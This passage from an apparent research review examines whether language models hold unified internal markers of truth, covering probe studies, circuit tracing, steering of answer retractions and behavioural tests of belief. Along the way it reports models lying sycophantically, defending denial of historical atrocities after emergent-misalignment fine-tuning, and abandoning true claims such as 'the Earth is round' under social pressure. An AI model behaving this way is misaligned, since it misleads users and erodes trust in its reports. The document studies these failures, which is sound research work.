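before and after changing the model's activations at layer 15. Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These are small effects. They raise the odds of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by about 5%, or lower them by about 7%. When the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11. The effective specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable, while the general direction made both answers more probable, and the wrong one by more.

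If the general direction were the marker of truth that the model uses, pushing the model toward truth along it should have helped. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be only a superposition of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence what the model writes. If so, the general direction is like v₁ + v₂. An observer could use it to detect falsehoods, but it would not correspond to a common marker in the model.

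However, the comparison was uneven because all the questions were factual and many of the specific directions came from factual datasets, while the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lying. The direction specific to sycophantic lying did even more harm than the general one. A fairer comparison would have used a general direction learned only from varied factual subjects. The test also covered only answers to questions, not advice or inference.

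### How fine-tuning changes the directions

Training can change how widely a truth direction applies. In the base versions of the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models.

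Fine-tuning might also have taught the chat models to treat what a user says as evidence. If so, their truth markers would still work and would mark the expert's answer as correct. Either way, transfer measured on a base model may not hold for the chat model built from it. In two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the effect appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

### What truth probes read when a model plays a character

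A chat model playing Darwin will assert that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. If a truth direction only encoded what the model was about to assert, its output should change to match the character's beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B and 15 characters (ten historical figures and five typical people of some era). For each character, they compared 120 false claims the person would have believed with 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

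They trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The lightest methods they used to induce the characters were a written instruction and a series of biographical questions and answers in the prompt. They also fine-tuned the models on 300 replies in character, and used Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a model to match a written description of a character's voice and worldview. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, which become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on narrow harmful material such as bad medical advice. To test whether a model was committed to a false claim, they had it assert the claim and then challenged it, and separately asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

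| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Change in probe score for false claims | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 replies in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the probe score is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse those who committed them, while the other two figures cover a wider range of topics.

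Instructions, examples in the prompt and ordinary fine-tuning made the models speak in character but barely changed the probe scores. The small change favoured the claims the character would have believed. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model defended 64.9% of the true claims the character would have accepted but only 14.2% of the false ones, often retracting a claim while still speaking as the character. If a model can assert a claim while marking it as false, the marker is separate from its output. This supports the truth direction, because System B's signal just before it answers "true" or "false" would change with the answer. The probe scores were also somewhat related to behaviour, with the fine-tuned characters defending about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

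The deeper kinds of training did change the probe readings. Open Character Training made Llama defend the character's errors about as often as emergent misalignment made it defend falsehoods, but the probe score changed less than half as much, so neither behaviour nor a probe is reliable on its own. After emergent misalignment, a newly trained probe pointed in a noticeably different direction from the old one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.58. That figure may exaggerate the change, given what Ying and colleagues found about angles. Probes from the original model detected shifts at least as large, so they still worked.

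Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to how plausible or coherent a claim sounds. After ordinary fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, but only 0.05 of that came from the training. Claims such as those about the aether already scored far above the average falsehood before anyone asked the model to play a character. A person might call such claims "less obviously false", but a single method of reading belief needs to distinguish how plausible a claim seems from whether the model accepts it.

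Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that role-play barely moves the truth direction also seems to conflict with Ying and colleagues' result, in which an instruction to pretend to be dishonest brought truth probes close to chance in the same model. However, the role-played Darwin sincerely believes what he says, while a dishonest character does not. The studies also differ in the layers they used. Ying and colleagues read layer 33, while Sturgeon and colleagues relied mainly on layer 56. When Sturgeon and colleagues applied probes trained on plain text to statements in a chat format, the AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but at chance between layers 24 and 30. Ying and colleagues trained their probes on chat-format replies, so a change of format can't be the whole explanation. Testing expectation-inverted lying at layer 56 would show whether the dishonest instruction disrupts the truth direction throughout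 the model or only in its middle layers.

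## Circuit and intervention studies of how models get facts right

A probe can detect a truth signal without showing how the model produced it or what the model does with it. To find out, researchers block, swap or amplify signals inside the model and see which changes alter the output. Some also trace circuits, the chains of components that lead from a prompt to an answer. The answers of Systems A and B depend on different parts, so interventions could in principle distinguish the two systems.

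### Knockout and patching

Many of these experiments target attention heads. At token i, a head computes

output = Σ A(i, j) · v_j

where v_j, the value vector, is the information that token j supplies, and the attention weight A(i, j) is the share of the output that comes from token j.

Suppose a model has answered "Columbia" to the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?" At the "Columbia" position, one attention head gives a weight of 0.7 to "South Carolina" and 0.3 to "Columbia". For simplicity, let their value vectors be single numbers, 2 for "South Carolina" and 1 for "Columbia". The head's output is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, and in a later layer any value above 1 counts as a sign that the answer fits the question.

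Attention knockout can show that the model needs some piece of information. When the weight on "South Carolina" is set to zero, the output falls to 0.3 and the sign disappears, so the model's assessment depended on information from the question. Patching shows what difference the content of that information makes by replacing a signal with one from another run. If "Ohio" has a value vector of −2, patching it in gives an output of −1.1.

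### Several routes to one answer

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced how a test model added 36 and 59, according to Fast Company Middle East. The model estimated the sum's rough size, separately estimated its last digit, and combined the two. Only 95 is both in the nineties and ends in 5. This process can produce the right answer without any step that marks "36 + 59 = 95" as true.

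Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found similar combinations of mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into features, then measured how pairs of features contributed to each attention score. The model seemed to use at least two mechanisms to complete the French for "the opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("big"). Suppressing features for "opposite" made the model offer synonyms of "small" instead, and suppressing features for adjectives had a similar but weaker effect.

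Separate contributions to an attention score can also add up. In a passage about an Aunt Mary Sue, Haiku completed a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". One contribution linked "Mary" to the word that had followed it before, and another linked features for the names of aunts and uncles. Each raised the score independently. Haiku was recalling the name from the prompt, though, and it might retrieve a fact stored in its weights differently.

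Whether a model answers may also depend on a signal that doesn't represent truth. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude's default was to decline unfamiliar questions, and that circuits for "known entities" could override this refusal, sometimes wrongly. A model that recognised a novelist's name but had not learned her birthplace might therefore name a town anyway. Recognition makes correct answers more likely, since models have learned more about familiar people, but it doesn't show whether a particular claim about them is true.

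All these routes could still feed into a single truth marker. To find out whether a model has a common way of assessing claims, researchers have to study how it checks them.

### Checking a claim without first working out the answer

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red". Two sets of attention heads checked directly whether the color matched the banana. The researchers had expected the model to retrieve the color of a banana and compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

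Some attention heads, called concordance heads, attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, while others, called discordance heads, did so when the two clashed. The concordance heads activated a feature for plausible properties of things, which fed into a "correct answer" feature and then into "Yes". The discordance heads activated a feature for discordant statements, which fed into a feature for false statements and then into "No".

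To test this account, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took a larger change than the reverse. This may be because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a claim, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. Similarly, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying, because the number is far too large.

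The same heads also seemed to check arithmetic. Asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, Haiku again showed no clear sign of computing the sum first. At "23", a feature for numbers five apart interacted with the "5" in the question, which increased the attention of the concordance heads. When the researchers changed the 5 to a 6, the discordance heads attended more instead. This is some of the most direct evidence for a shared checking mechanism, because System B would use unrelated procedures for questions about bananas and sums. But the researchers report interventions only for the banana question, and both prompts asked for a yes or no, so the experiments do not show whether these heads matter when the model plans a recipe or adds up a bill.

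Asked a multiple-choice question, Haiku correctly chose 1945 as the year the Second World War ended. Some attention heads attended to options that carried "correct answer" features, and moving those features to a wrong option could change the model's choice. This is slightly broader evidence that the model uses these features, because they affected which answer it selected, not just whether it wrote "Yes" or "No". But the test was still a quiz, and the researchers couldn't fully trace how the model had recognised the correct option.

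Kamath and colleagues conclude that models have distinct mechanisms for computing answers and for validating them, and they cite similar results from open models. *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, an article on the news site The Decoder, goes further. It reports that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Kamath and colleagues did not report that the mechanisms were unconnected. The checking heads relied on features for "banana" and "yellow", which the model may well also use when someone asks what color a banana is. To test for a connection, researchers would have to trace both tasks and intervene on the parts they share.

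Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the study, has compared a model that contradicts itself to a book that calls pizza the best food on one page and pasta on another. Nobody would ask what the book really thinks. But Haiku seems to have used the same attention heads to check a fruit's color and a sum, and a book has nothing comparable that checks both pages.

### Two sources of information about whether an answer is right

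The banana study traced how a model judges someone else's claim. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied signals of whether models' own answers were right. They used 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions. For each model, they trained a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, usually from the model's activations at the words that gave the answer, such as "Columbia".

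They first measured how strongly the probe's prediction depended on attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". The measurements formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. They then blocked attention to those key words in every layer up to the one the probe used. They called an example question-anchored if the prediction flipped and answer-anchored if it stayed the same. Blocking attention to randomly chosen question words made almost no difference.

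This sorting rule may make the two groups look more distinct than they are. An example whose score moved from 0.55 to 0.45 would count as question-anchored, while one that moved from 0.95 to 0.55 would count as answer-anchored despite the larger change. The two clusters are better evidence for separate pathways because the researchers found them before sorting the examples.

In a second test, the researchers started with questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with one from another question. The old answer would then normally be wrong, so a signal that tracked truth should change. The probe's prediction flipped much more often for question-anchored examples than for answer-anchored ones. In a third test, the researchers ran each answer through the model without its question. The scores changed substantially for question-anchored examples but stayed about the same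 for answer-anchored ones.

Luo and colleagues describe both pathways as encoding truthfulness, but the second may not track truth in the sense used here. "It is Columbia" is right if someone has asked for the capital of South Carolina and wrong if they have asked for the capital of Ohio. A signal that is the same in both cases must depend on something other than truth that tends to accompany right answers, perhaps how common the answer is. But a longer answer may restate the whole claim, and a probe that reads the last word could then assess the claim without the question.

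Models used the question-anchored pathway more often for questions about well-known people and things, which they also answered more accurately, and the answer-anchored pathway more often for obscure subjects. Unlike the division in System B, this one doesn't follow subject matter. A model might use the question to assess a claim about a famous city but rely on cues in its own answer for a claim about an obscure city, even though both claims are about geography.

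Two pathways could still lead to a common marker. Luo and colleagues compared a single probe with a pair of probes, each trained on one pathway. A third classifier read the unaltered activations, estimated which pathway was in use, and weighted the two probes accordingly. The results for Llama-3-8B, as AUROC, were:

| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
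| One probe | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| Two ordinary probes | 0.891 | 0.787 | 0.846 | 0.712 |
| Two specialised probes, weighted at random | 0.755 | 0.692 | 0.799 | 0.666 |
| Two specialised probes, weighted by pathway | 0.921 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.746 |

A single probe did nearly as well as the specialised pair, so the two pathways may produce signals in similar formats, though the poor results with random weighting suggest that the formats are not identical. Part of the pair's advantage may also come from information about which pathway was in use. Question-anchored answers were right more often, so this information helps predict whether an answer is right, even if both pathways write to the same marker.

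### Wrong answers that a model could have corrected

If a model uses one mechanism to write an answer and another to check it, the two may disagree. Yang and Jia (2025) collected such cases in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" when asked to name a politician born in New York City, yet give a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. Yang and Jia kept wrong answers only if the model's replies to these separate questions contradicted them. They then had the model continue from the wrong answer to see whether it would retract the answer.

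The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. On questions like the one about the politician, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 25.8% of its wrong answers, Olmo2-7B 13.2% and Qwen2.5-7B 11.2%. On questions asking for the child of a named parent, they retracted 14.8%, 1.5% and 2.9%, respectively. The answers they did retract were usually wrong.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained probes on right and wrong answers to other factual questions and read them just after the model had given its answer. The probes' scores separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, but predicted much better which answers the model would retract. So during generation, the models often seemed to treat an answer as correct even though they contradicted it when asked about it directly. It is unclear how often this happens in general, because Yang and Jia chose questions that tend to produce errors and kept only errors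 the model could have recognised.

Steering showed that the signal affected behavior. The researchers took a difference-in-means direction from the probe's training data and added or subtracted it at the last token of a new answer. Pushing toward "incorrect" made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, and pushing toward "correct" reduced retractions to nearly zero.

Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B stopped immediately after 74% of its answers to the questions about people's birthplaces and professions. When steered toward "incorrect", it almost never stopped there, and often added details such as a birthplace that could expose the mistake. Yang and Jia therefore repeated the experiment with the word "is" after each answer, so that the model had to continue. They also patched components from a steered run into an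 unsteered one to see which ones produced the effect.

| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong answers retracted | Retractions that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 82.5% |
| Steered toward "correct" | 32.1% | 98.5% |
| Steered toward "incorrect" | 97.2% | 50.3% |
| Only attention weights patched from the "incorrect" run | 59.4% | 76.9% |
| Only value vectors patched from the "incorrect" run | 97.8% | 50.7% |

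Patching the value vectors reproduced nearly all of the effect, while patching the attention weights did little. Steering therefore worked mainly by changing the information that the answer passed to later tokens, not by making those tokens attend to it more. When steered toward "incorrect," the model also retracted about as many right answers as wrong ones, so its retractions followed the signal whether or not the signal was accurate.

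This is better evidence of use, in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, than a changed TRUE or FALSE label, because nobody had asked the model to assess its answer. The direction came from general trivia questions, yet it affected answers about politicians and celebrities' children. It also had some effect in mathematics. When the researchers applied it where Llama-3.1-8B had made a mistake in a word problem, the model went on to reach the correct solution in 20% of cases.

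There are two possible explanations for why this signal disagrees with the model's direct answers. The model may have separate truth-sensitive states for producing claims and for assessing them. Or it may have a single marker that it sets from whatever information is active at the time. Clinton is a politician with strong ties to New York, so the model might set the marker to "correct" while writing her name. A question about her birthplace would then activate the fact that she was born elsewhere, which would change the marker. Researchers could decide between these explanations by reading the same probe while the model judges the claim "Hillary Clinton was born in New York City".

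On either explanation, the model falls short on coherence. An observer who read the probe while the model answered would report that it believed Clinton met the description, while an observer who asked the model where she was born would report that it believed she did not. Even a unified truth representation would not give the model a stable belief about every fact if its value depended on what the model had just retrieved.

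After Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to confirm right answers and reject wrong ones, it retracted 84.5% of its wrong answers on one set of questions and 90.3% on the other. The original probe's scores matched the facts more closely than before, and the original steering direction still controlled retraction. The fine-tuning seems to have made an existing signal more accurate rather than adding a separate one.

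### One slot for a color and separate routers for belief and reality

A model also has to distinguish claims it treats as true from claims it only attributes to someone. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models handle short stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The models in the study did this without tagging each color as belief or reality, which is how System A could do it.

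The researchers searched for a small set of directions in activation space, which they called a value slot. Copying the part of the activation along these directions from a story with a different color would make the model answer with that color. They trained one slot on questions about Anna's belief and another on questions about reality, then tested each on the other kind of question. On average, each slot controlled the other kind of answer 95% as well as its own in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. The slot thus held the color in the same way whether it was Anna's belief or the fact.

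The model distinguished belief from reality using another set of directions, which the researchers called a router, at the last token of the question. They took the router from a story in which someone held a belief about a different object of a different color, and copied it into the run on Anna's story. The model answered with the color Anna believed the cup to be rather than the color from the other story, so the router did not carry a color itself. A router copied from a statement about reality made the model give the cup's actual color, and both swaps worked in every case tested. When the researchers removed the belief router from OLMo-2 during an ordinary run, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 95.6% to zero, so the model also needed the router when nothing had been swapped.

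The belief and reality routers were separate mechanisms. In the main tests, using the wrong router had at most 16% of the effect of using the right one, and the two sets of directions were nearly at right angles.

Beliefs also reached the slot by two routes, since the text could state Anna's belief outright or the model could infer it from what she had seen. In the base models, a slot trained on one kind of belief controlled the other kind 74% to 97% as well as it controlled its own. Yet changing what the character saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases when the belief was inferred, and had little effect when it was stated. This is a direct example of different mechanisms producing results in the same format.

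In one Qwen model, a linear probe at the color word identified whether the word came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality, with perfect accuracy in nearly every layer. But the slot that controlled the answer did not distinguish the two. The router at the end of the question selected the answer, though a researcher who relied on the probe might have placed the distinction at the color word.

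This is evidence that models hold content in a partly unified way, and weaker evidence about truth. The model uses the same format for a color whoever believes it, then selects between views when a question requires it. If models handle their own knowledge the same way, they may not need to attach a lasting mark of truth to each claim, because the way they retrieve a claim could serve the same purpose. But the study concerns beliefs that a story ascribes to characters, and "reality" is whatever the story states. A model can follow a story about a red cup without believing that the cup exists. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the router meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. A useful next test would be whether the reality router also affects answers about facts learned in training, such as the color of a banana.

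### Strengthening one candidate answer over another

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave a model prompts that contradicted what it had learned, unlike the stories about cups, where the text supplies both colors. In one example, the researchers tell the model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, then ask it for the capital of France. The model reasons in writing before it gives a final answer.

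The researchers measured how strongly each candidate was present during this reasoning. They copied an activation from it, used it to replace the activation for "x" in a separate run of the model with a prompt such as "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the output mentioned Paris or New York. They repeated this across layers and tokens. If Paris appeared for 600 of 4,000 activations and New York for 1,000, their scores would be 0.15 and 0.25, and New York would be dominant by 0.10.

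In Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B, the dominant candidate predicted the final answer. Strengthening a chosen candidate during the reasoning steered the answer to it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. These interventions show that the representations affect what the model writes, but not that the model relies on a marker of truth, because a model can represent New York without representing it as the capital of France. Some prompts told the model to treat the user as authoritative. A model that answered "New York" after that instruction might have accepted the claim for the sake of the task without believing it. The study counts any representation that emerges in response to an input as a belief, so its definition does not distinguish accepting a claim from believing it.

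### What an intervention can miss

Interventions can give misleading results when several components do the same job. Suppose either of two heads can identify a false claim on its own. Knocking out just one changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them separately might conclude that neither matters. Kamath and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in prompts about aunts' names. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, apparently because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many.

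Interventions can also overstate a component's role. Amplifying one head until the answer flips shows that the head can change the answer, but the head may contribute little in an ordinary run. Removing a component from an ordinary run, as Steele and colleagues did with the routers, is a better test of whether the model depends on it.

Circuit traces are also incomplete. Kamath and colleagues' method breaks down the attention score between two tokens but does not fully explain why one token gets more attention than the others. Some inputs to the features they studied were hidden in the part of the activation that the sparse autoencoders failed to reconstruct. They also warn that a head, such as a "concordance head", may have other roles in other prompts.

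The studies also cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Most of the retraction and story experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Steele and colleagues used only a few sentence templates. The effective layers for steering retraction also differed between models, so even if several models have a similar signal, it may be in different layers in each. Yang and Jia left out models trained to reason at length, because such models often interrupt themselves to correct a mistake. The most capable systems of 2026 reason this way, and they may check their answers against their stored knowledge more often than the models in the study did.

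The main limitation of these studies is that they examined different tasks in different models. None tested how one model uses the same fact in a direct answer, a true-or-false judgement, a piece of advice and an inference. Repeating such a test with facts from several subjects could show whether the model is closer to System A or to System B.

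## Behavioural studies of whether one belief explains many answers

A person's belief that it will probably rain explains why they say so when asked, pack an umbrella, and turn down a bet that the day will stay dry. Several recent studies test whether one belief can explain a language model's answers in the same way. Unlike the circuit studies, some of them collect a report, a decision and a bet from one model about the same case. Most need only the model's outputs, so they can cover models whose activations outsiders cannot read.

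### When decisions reveal more than a stated probability

The simplest approach is to ask a model how likely something is and check whether it acts on its answer. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability p is the belief the model acts on, it should include everything relevant that the model has worked out about the patient. Once an observer knows p, the action a should reveal nothing more about whether the patient is ill:

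Pr(ill | p, a) = Pr(ill | p)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of being ill and recommends screening half of them. If 30% of the patients it would screen turn out to be ill, and only 10% of the others, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model whose decisions do this cannot be a roughly rational agent that believes the probabilities it states, whatever it values. In four medical settings, the models' decisions contained such extra information, but only a little in the strongest models.

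### One number behind sixteen answers

A stated probability is only one answer among many, and it may be a poor measure of what guides the rest. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore infer a model's belief from its answers. For each case, they look for one number z between 0 and 1, the latent belief variable, that predicts everything the model says and chooses about that case. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

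logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

where a = 1 means that the model takes the action, such as recommending a test, and logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) stretches probabilities onto a scale with no upper or lower limit. Each kind of question has its own α and β. Because β must be positive, a higher z always makes the action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/β, and β determines how sharply its choices change around that point. When the question asks for a probability, they assume that the model's answers scatter around z itself.

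A model that follows the instruction to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20% should switch to recommending screening at z = 0.2, which requires α = 1.39β. The table gives the predicted chance that two such models recommend screening.

| Latent belief z | Noisy model (α = 1.39, β = 1) | Decisive model (α = 4.16, β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 8% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
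| 30% | 63% | 83% |

For the decisive model at z = 0.3, the formula gives 4.16 + 3 × (−0.85) = 1.61, or a probability of 83%. An observer who had seen this model put the risk at about 30% and call the disease "somewhat unlikely" could infer that z was near 0.3 and predict that the model would recommend screening.

The test is meaningful only if the formula relating z to the answers is simple. Otherwise, a single number could encode all the answers, which is the same problem that overly powerful probes have. Wilder argues more generally in a blog post that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences, so being predictable is not enough for having beliefs.

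Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Kidney disease: does a patient from a US health survey have chronic kidney disease, given facts such as age, blood pressure history and body mass index?
- Werewolf: is a certain player secretly a werewolf, given the transcript of a party game of hidden roles that language models played against each other?
- Social science: did the people in condition A of a survey experiment score higher on average than those in condition B?

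They asked for sixteen outputs per case. Three were probability judgements: a number, a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen were decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other twelve presented four decision thresholds in three ways each. For example, the 20% threshold was presented as an instruction to act at a probability of 20%, as a bet that gains four points if the patient is ill and loses one if not, and as a warning that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The bet has the same threshold because its expected gain, 4p − (1 − p), is positive only when p, the probability of illness, is above 0.2.

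The nine models were Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each model and domain, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on most of the cases and tested it on about a fifth that they had set aside. They predicted the thirteen decisions from the three probability judgements, and then the reverse.

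For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance works like AUROC but also covers answers with more than two options, so guessing again scores 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). Less capable models scored much lower. Their chance of acting still rose with z, but weakly and noisily, whereas the highly capable models came close to switching from not acting to acting at a fixed value of z. In the best models, predictions from the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance concordance of predictions from all the other answers together, which agrees with what Yamin and colleagues found.

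### Transfer to new questions and new subjects

A formula fitted separately to each kind of question could succeed by learning that question's quirks. Smolin and Wilder therefore tried a version with one α and one β for every decision, and inserted the threshold τ that the prompt implied:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They fitted it to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted the third, then did the same with the three domains, and finally did both at once. For the most capable models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. So an observer could learn how such a model turns its estimates into decisions about patients and survey experiments, and use that to predict its votes in Werewolf.

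The predictions for less capable models got considerably worse. One reason is that these models treated equivalent decisions differently. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an instruction with the same threshold. Smolin and Wilder point out that this may be risk aversion rather than a change of belief. A model that gives an event a 60% probability but rejects a favourable bet on it could still have a stable estimate that it converts inconsistently into choices.

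They also tested whether two numbers per case would predict a model's answers better than one. A second number should improve the predictions if the model had one estimate for reporting and another for deciding, and the two diverged from case to case. It made almost no difference across the 27 combinations of model and domain. A more flexible curve relating z to the answers did not help either. This is evidence against a large difference between the estimates capable models report and the ones they use for decisions, at least when they judge the probability of a single event.

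### Why System B could pass

The study shows that one number is enough to account for many answers about one question. It does not show that a model uses one format for all questions, because Smolin and Wilder infer a new z for every case, and any process could have produced it. Suppose System B's table gives a match strength of 0.9 for "Tripoli is in Libya", and its comparison of animals gives a closeness of 0.1 for "hyenas live in fresh water". Asked about Tripoli, System B reports 90%, accepts an even bet, and recommends a flight to Libya. Asked about hyenas, it reports 10%, declines the bet, and advises a zoo against building a pond. One number fits each set of answers, even though separate procedures produced the two numbers.

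The transfer between domains could also occur if a model used a different procedure for each subject, because any system that estimates probabilities sensibly and follows instructions about thresholds will have similar values of α and β in every domain. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

The answers about a single case need not come from a shared state either. Each of the sixteen prompts contained the full case and asked the model to reason before answering. Two doctors who trained at the same hospital might read a patient's chart separately, one to estimate the risk and the other to decide on a test. One number could fit both answers, even though no single mental state produced them. Similarly, a model may form an estimate in one way when it reports and in another when it decides. The high R² values require only that the two estimates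 are usually close.

### Belief during reasoning

The estimate can also change while a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half the variation among a model's answers to the same case depended on which passage it had written. For example, if one passage focused on a player's evasive remarks and another on his helpful vote, the model might give consistently higher probabilities after the first.

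In a second experiment, the researchers collected all sixteen outputs after each of 20 passages per case. Other answers after the same passage generally predicted an answer better than answers after a different passage did, sometimes by a wide margin. Answers after a different passage still had some predictive value, so part of the belief seems to come from the weights and the facts of the case, and part from a particular run of reasoning.

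A probe that reads the activation at the end of the question would miss any conclusion the model reaches afterwards. Written reasoning could also keep answers consistent even if separate mechanisms produce them. Once a model has written that a patient's age and blood pressure make kidney disease likely, every later answer can draw on that sentence. The mechanisms would then share information through English text, and the activations might contain no general marker of truth.

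### Basic convictions under conversational pressure

Smolin and Wilder varied the question while keeping the facts of the case the same, whereas Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, argued with the model about one claim at a time. They did this to find out whether models have core beliefs, which are commitments that support so many other beliefs that a person will keep them even when she can't answer an argument against them. They chose five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4.

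Each conversation began with a false statement, such as "The Earth is flat", which the model rejected. The researchers then applied four kinds of pressure, none of which gave evidence about the claim itself:

- They argued that the model only repeats its training data and can't check any of it.
- They appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust them.
- They used the model's earlier concessions against it.
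- They criticised the way it argued, for instance by accusing it of conceding a point and then avoiding the consequences.

They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement, but not if it still affirmed the truth with less confidence.

The first eight models, available in October 2025, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models. All of them gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and the appeal to friendship was enough to persuade them. The eight successors tested in February 2026 included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Some of these resisted the appeals to friendship and rejected the premises of the arguments. They eventually gave in too, usually after conceding that they could not independently verify their own reasoning and then applying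 that concession to the claim.

The paper shows that such failures occur but not how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model gave way in any one run. They also grouped "I suspend judgement" with "the Earth is flat", though the first is a much smaller retreat. They did not test less central claims or put people through the same conversations, so it is unclear whether the models gave up these five claims less readily than ordinary ones, or more readily than a person would. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether a conversation stopped once the model gave way, so it is hard to tell how long the reversals lasted.

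These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because a model's answers can agree with one another at one moment and still change together after an argument. For example, after stating that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o gave a matching account of ships, saying that they fade into haze instead of dipping below the horizon. Sokol and colleagues caution that the model may have been reasoning from a supposition, even though their prompts discouraged this.

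Giving way also doesn't show whether a model's truth tracking is unified. An argument could flip System A's single flag but leave System B still answering from its table. A model might also say that the Earth is flat while still marking the claim as false internally, much as Llama 3.3 70B did with some claims it made in character. Sokol and colleagues suggest reading a model's internal representation of the claim when it gives way, which would help separate these possibilities.

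### Stated reasons and actual reasons

A model that reports its probabilities well may still report its reasons badly. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this with choices between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In one theme, the options were drugs rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The other two themes were public policy and software. In every pair, each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model had to choose an option and name the attribute that mattered most.

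For each model and theme, Freedman and Toni estimated the weight of every attribute from choices on 400 problems, using

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + Σ β_f · d_f

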